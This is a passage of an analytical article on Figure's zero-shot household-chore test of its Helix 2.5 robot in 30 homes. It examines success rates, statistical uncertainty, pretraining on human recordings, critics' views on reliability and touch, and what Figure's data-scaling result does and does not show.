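The criteria allowed no partial credit. Folding a towel but missing the basket counted as a failure for that towel, and a trial ended as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. After a failed grasp, the robots could step back, change their stance or walk round to the other side of the bed and try again. People scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, and left the towels and bedding randomly crumpled.

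Figure calls the test zero-shot because it had collected no data in the 30 homes and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the task training data. An AI model looked for overlaps between the test objects and those in the training data, and people checked its findings. But Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores elsewhere, with a separate version of the network for each. Helix 2.5 didn't work out how to make a bed from a spoken request, so the test measured whether it could do a practised chore in a new home.

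The column without pretraining shows results for a network that started from random values and learned the chores from the same task data as Helix 2.5. Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour. The two networks also had the same model design and test conditions, so pretraining on Index almost certainly caused the difference. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was also blind. If that means the testers didn't know which network was running, they could probably have guessed after a few trials because one network failed so often, but guessing could hardly have turned 35 successes into 237.

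However, a network that starts from random values is a weak baseline, because most VLAs, including Helix 02, start from a model already trained on web images and text. The comparison shows that Index is far better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual pretraining.

Figure adds that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, but Index is very large. It grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 50,400 hours a day, so 1.9% of one day's recordings could be as much as 960 hours of people folding towels. For comparison, the Toyota team used about 1,700 hours of pretraining data in total.

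### How far the 56% can be trusted

If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for Helix 2.5's success rate would be about 52% to 61%. But the trials took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 in each. If a bedroom is too narrow for the robot to get round the bed, every attempt to make that bed is likely to fail for the same reason. Later trials in that home then add little information about how the robot would do in another.

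Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are. At ρ = 0, home makes no difference. At ρ = 1, every trial in a home has the same result, so 14 trials are worth no more than one.

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
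| 0.1 | 183 | 49% to 63% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46% to 66% |
| 1 | 30 | 39% to 72% |

A ρ between 0.1 and 0.3 seems plausible, but determining it would require results for each home. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports at least one success in every home, which rules out a ρ of 1.

No statistical interval accounts for the difference between these homes and others. Figure chose the homes, all in one region, and supplied the objects. 极客公园's reporter thought the homes in the videos still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. A home where a family has lived for ten years has more clutter on the floor and people who get in the way.

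Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes, which is much better evidence than a short clip. But if the 420 trials averaged three minutes each, they would have lasted 21 hours in total, and the video would cover at most about a fifth of that time.

### Minutes per chore

Figure set a time limit for each item, and the limits add up to generous totals. The times in the last column come from the demonstration video, as 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes it, and aren't averages of the trials.

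| Chore | Time limit | Time in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | 1 minute per toy, 13 to 15 minutes in all | About 1.5 minutes |
| Folding four towels | 3 minutes per towel, 12 minutes in all | Over 5 minutes |
| Making a bed | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet, 4 minutes in all | Not given |

The robot took more than 75 seconds per towel, several times as long as a person would. The tidying was surprisingly quick. Picking up thirteen toys in a minute and a half would mean about seven seconds per toy, including walking, so the video may show fewer toys than the trials used. A person also handed the robot the basket in the video.

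Speed matters less in a home than on a car assembly line, because no one is waiting for the robot to finish each item. An owner who is out at work may not care whether the laundry takes five minutes or fifty, but will care if they come home to a half-made bed or a robot that has stopped in the middle of the room.

### Reliability and generalisation

Tony Zhao runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics and helped create the ACT policy. According to 极客公园, Zhao responded to Figure's announcement by writing that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability. Alongside the 237 successes there were 183 failures, and homes contain breakable things, children and pets.

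Sunday's own robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. The gap between this and the 62% for Figure's robot is partly because each Sunday trial was a single garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in the basket. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, 62% for four implies about 89% for one. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. Sunday's robot was still much more reliable at folding, although garments and towels are different jobs and the conditions may also have differed.

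The same calculation gives a success rate of about 94% for each toy and 91% for each of the four parts of making a bed. Helix 2.5 usually succeeds at each small step but fails at whole chores because they have many steps. A home robot that could ask for help when it got stuck, such as with a toy under the sofa, might be useful long before it could finish a chore alone.

Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further than Zhao. He argued that a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so a 44% failure rate proves that imitation learning doesn't generalise.

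This definition combines the ability to apply learned skills in new homes with reliability, and the two are better treated separately. A robot that fails at 44% of chores both in new homes and in its training home has carried over everything it learned, but it is unreliable. Figure's comparison of Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 suggests something similar. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did in the place where it had learned the same chores, and Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the finding with π0.5 that unfamiliar surroundings are no longer the main reason robots fail at simple chores. It also means that Figure's robots were unreliable at these chores even in a familiar place.

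### A shortage of robot data

The robots are much less reliable than programs that write text, and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames a lack of training data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. People had already written that text for their own purposes, so companies only had to collect it, but no comparable store of robot movements exists.

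Goldberg considers three ways to create a dataset for training robots and finds each inadequate. Teleoperation produces the right kind of data, but a person must operate the robot for every hour recorded. Simulation has worked for walking and acrobatics, but much less well for handling objects. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't show the exact 3D position of every finger joint, and human hands differ from robot grippers.

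Index is meant to avoid the first difficulty by recording people instead of robots. It grows by 35 minutes of recordings every second, which is 2,100 times as fast as real time. At that rate, recording 100,000 years of human activity would take about 48 years. The comparison is loose, because an hour of reading and an hour of housework don't contain the same amount of useful information, and Figure could collect data faster. Still, it suggests that Goldberg's gap would take decades rather than millennia to close at today's rate of collection.

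Before Index, robots in Figure's *Project Go-Big* learned to walk through cluttered rooms using only video that people had recorded from their own point of view. Figure arranged to collect such video with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. But choosing a path through a room takes only a direction and a speed, so the robots didn't have to learn finger positions from the video.

For handling objects, other laboratories have found that human video works best as an addition to robot data. Physical Intelligence trained models on different amounts of robot data, then added the same human recordings to each one's fine-tuning. It reports that a model trained on little robot data represented human hands and robot arms as unrelated. Models trained on more varied robot data represented the two more similarly and could use what the people in the recordings did. For these models, the human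 recordings nearly doubled performance in situations that only those recordings had covered.

NVIDIA found a similar benefit for its humanoid model GR00T N1.5. The model succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 15% of attempts, and in 55% after further training on videos of people handling those objects. The second test was therefore no longer zero-shot for the objects. That may not matter much for a home robot if an owner can film a new coffee machine in use and the robot learns from the video.

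Figure reversed the order by pretraining Helix 2.5 on human behaviour alone and adding robot data only to teach the three chores. The increase from 8% to 56% is the best evidence so far that robots can learn from recordings of people much of what Goldberg expects them to learn from robot data.

### Robots that learn at work

Goldberg's remedy is to make robots useful now, using ordinary engineering where learning falls short, and to let them collect data as they work. Amazon's Robin arms do this, and the outcomes of their past picks trained the model that chooses the next one. NEO applies the idea to homes, where its first owners will in effect help train later versions, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

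Recordings from a working fleet have an advantage over laboratory demonstrations because they show how to recover from situations that no demonstration covered. When the policy strays into such a situation, the operator takes over, and the recording captures the recovery. The recordings also include the robot's joint angles and motor forces, which films of people do not.

The obstacle is the size of the fleet. If 10,000 NEOs each needed one teleoperated hour a day, 1X would collect 10,000 hours daily, about a fifth of what Index gains. At $20 an hour, the operators would cost $200,000 a day. 1X would also need 10,000 households willing to pay for a robot that can't yet do most chores by itself, and to let strangers see inside their homes until it can.

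### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more video will help much. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the signals that mattered. Dexterity depends heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and nobody has a good way to record what they sense or a large collection of such recordings.

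Brooks points to an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. With anaesthetised fingertips, the person can still see and use all their muscles, but fumbles and takes about four times as long.

A simple calculation shows what a camera misses. Two fingertips hold a glass of mass m by pressing on opposite sides with a force N each. If μ is the coefficient of friction, the glass stays up only if

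N ≥ mg/(2μ)

where g is gravitational acceleration. For a dry glass of 300 g with μ at 0.5, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.2, the figure is over 7 newtons. Because neither the glass nor a hard fingertip visibly bends, both grips look the same on film. A policy that copies only the positions of the fingers could drop the wet glass, and one that always squeezes hard could break a thin one.

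Brooks's argument that robots need a fine sense of touch is weaker where the effects of force are visible. A cushion dents, a towel stretches, and a slipping cup changes position between two images. Robots have learned to fold laundry mainly from cameras and joint angles, so they can do plenty of housework without fine touch. The argument is strongest for jobs such as turning a key, doing up a button or finding the end of a roll of tape.

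Robot makers have started to add touch sensing. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes an early version, in which the parcel-sorting policy received data on the forces the robot exerted on its surroundings, so it could detect the moment of contact. Figure reports that Helix 02, using Figure 03's fingertip sensors and palm cameras, could take out single pills, dispense set volumes from a syringe and pick small, irregular objects out of clutter. These tasks are close to what Brooks thinks today's humanoids won't learn, but Figure presented them as demonstrations rather than counted trials.

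NEO's new hands have touch sensing and force control, and tendons pull the fingers much as in a human hand. The hands are also water-resistant, which a robot needs to wash dishes. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, welcomes the hardware but notes that NEO still lacks the reliable autonomy to use it in everyday chores.

Adding touch sensors to a robot doesn't fully answer Brooks's objection, because a policy can only learn to use readings that appear in its training data. Ordinary video of people contains no such readings, so they have to come from robots at work, from operators who can feel what the robot touches, or from people wearing gloves with sensors. All of these methods are slower than collecting video. It may be enough for a robot to learn what to do from video and how hard to press from a smaller amount of robot data.

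### What Figure's scaling result answers

Figure's best argument that more data will help comes from a separate experiment. The company trained four models of the same size on one, two, four and eight portions of Index, gave them the same task training, and measured how well each predicted the next movement in recordings held out of training. The error fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure used the results from the first three models to forecast the error of the fourth, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change in error from the first model to the fourth.

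Language-model developers rely on trends like this to decide whether a larger training run is worth its price, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power. The result is encouraging for Goldberg's question because the robot's policy kept improving as the collection of recordings of people grew, at least over three doublings.

But 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* makes clear that the trend is in prediction error, not in chores completed, and the two needn't improve together. A policy can have a low average prediction error and still fail to grasp a towel, because the half-second when the fingers close on it contributes very little to the average.

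The amount of data needed to make a robot reliable at tidying toys depends on how quickly failures fall as Index grows, which is not yet known. To put away all 14 toys in 99% of attempts, the robot could fail on only about 0.07% of toys, compared with roughly 6% now, a ninety-fold improvement. If each doubling of Index halved the failures, six or seven doublings would be enough. If each doubling removed only a tenth of them, it would take more than 40 doublings, or over a trillion times as much data. Figure could narrow this range by testing all four models in the same homes and publishing their success rates.

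The trend and the 30-home test do little to answer Brooks's question. A clumsy grip won't damage towels, duvets or most toys, so a robot can do well at all three chores without judging force precisely. A better test would use wet glasses, jar lids and shirt buttons in the same 30 homes, once with the fingertip sensors on and once with them off.
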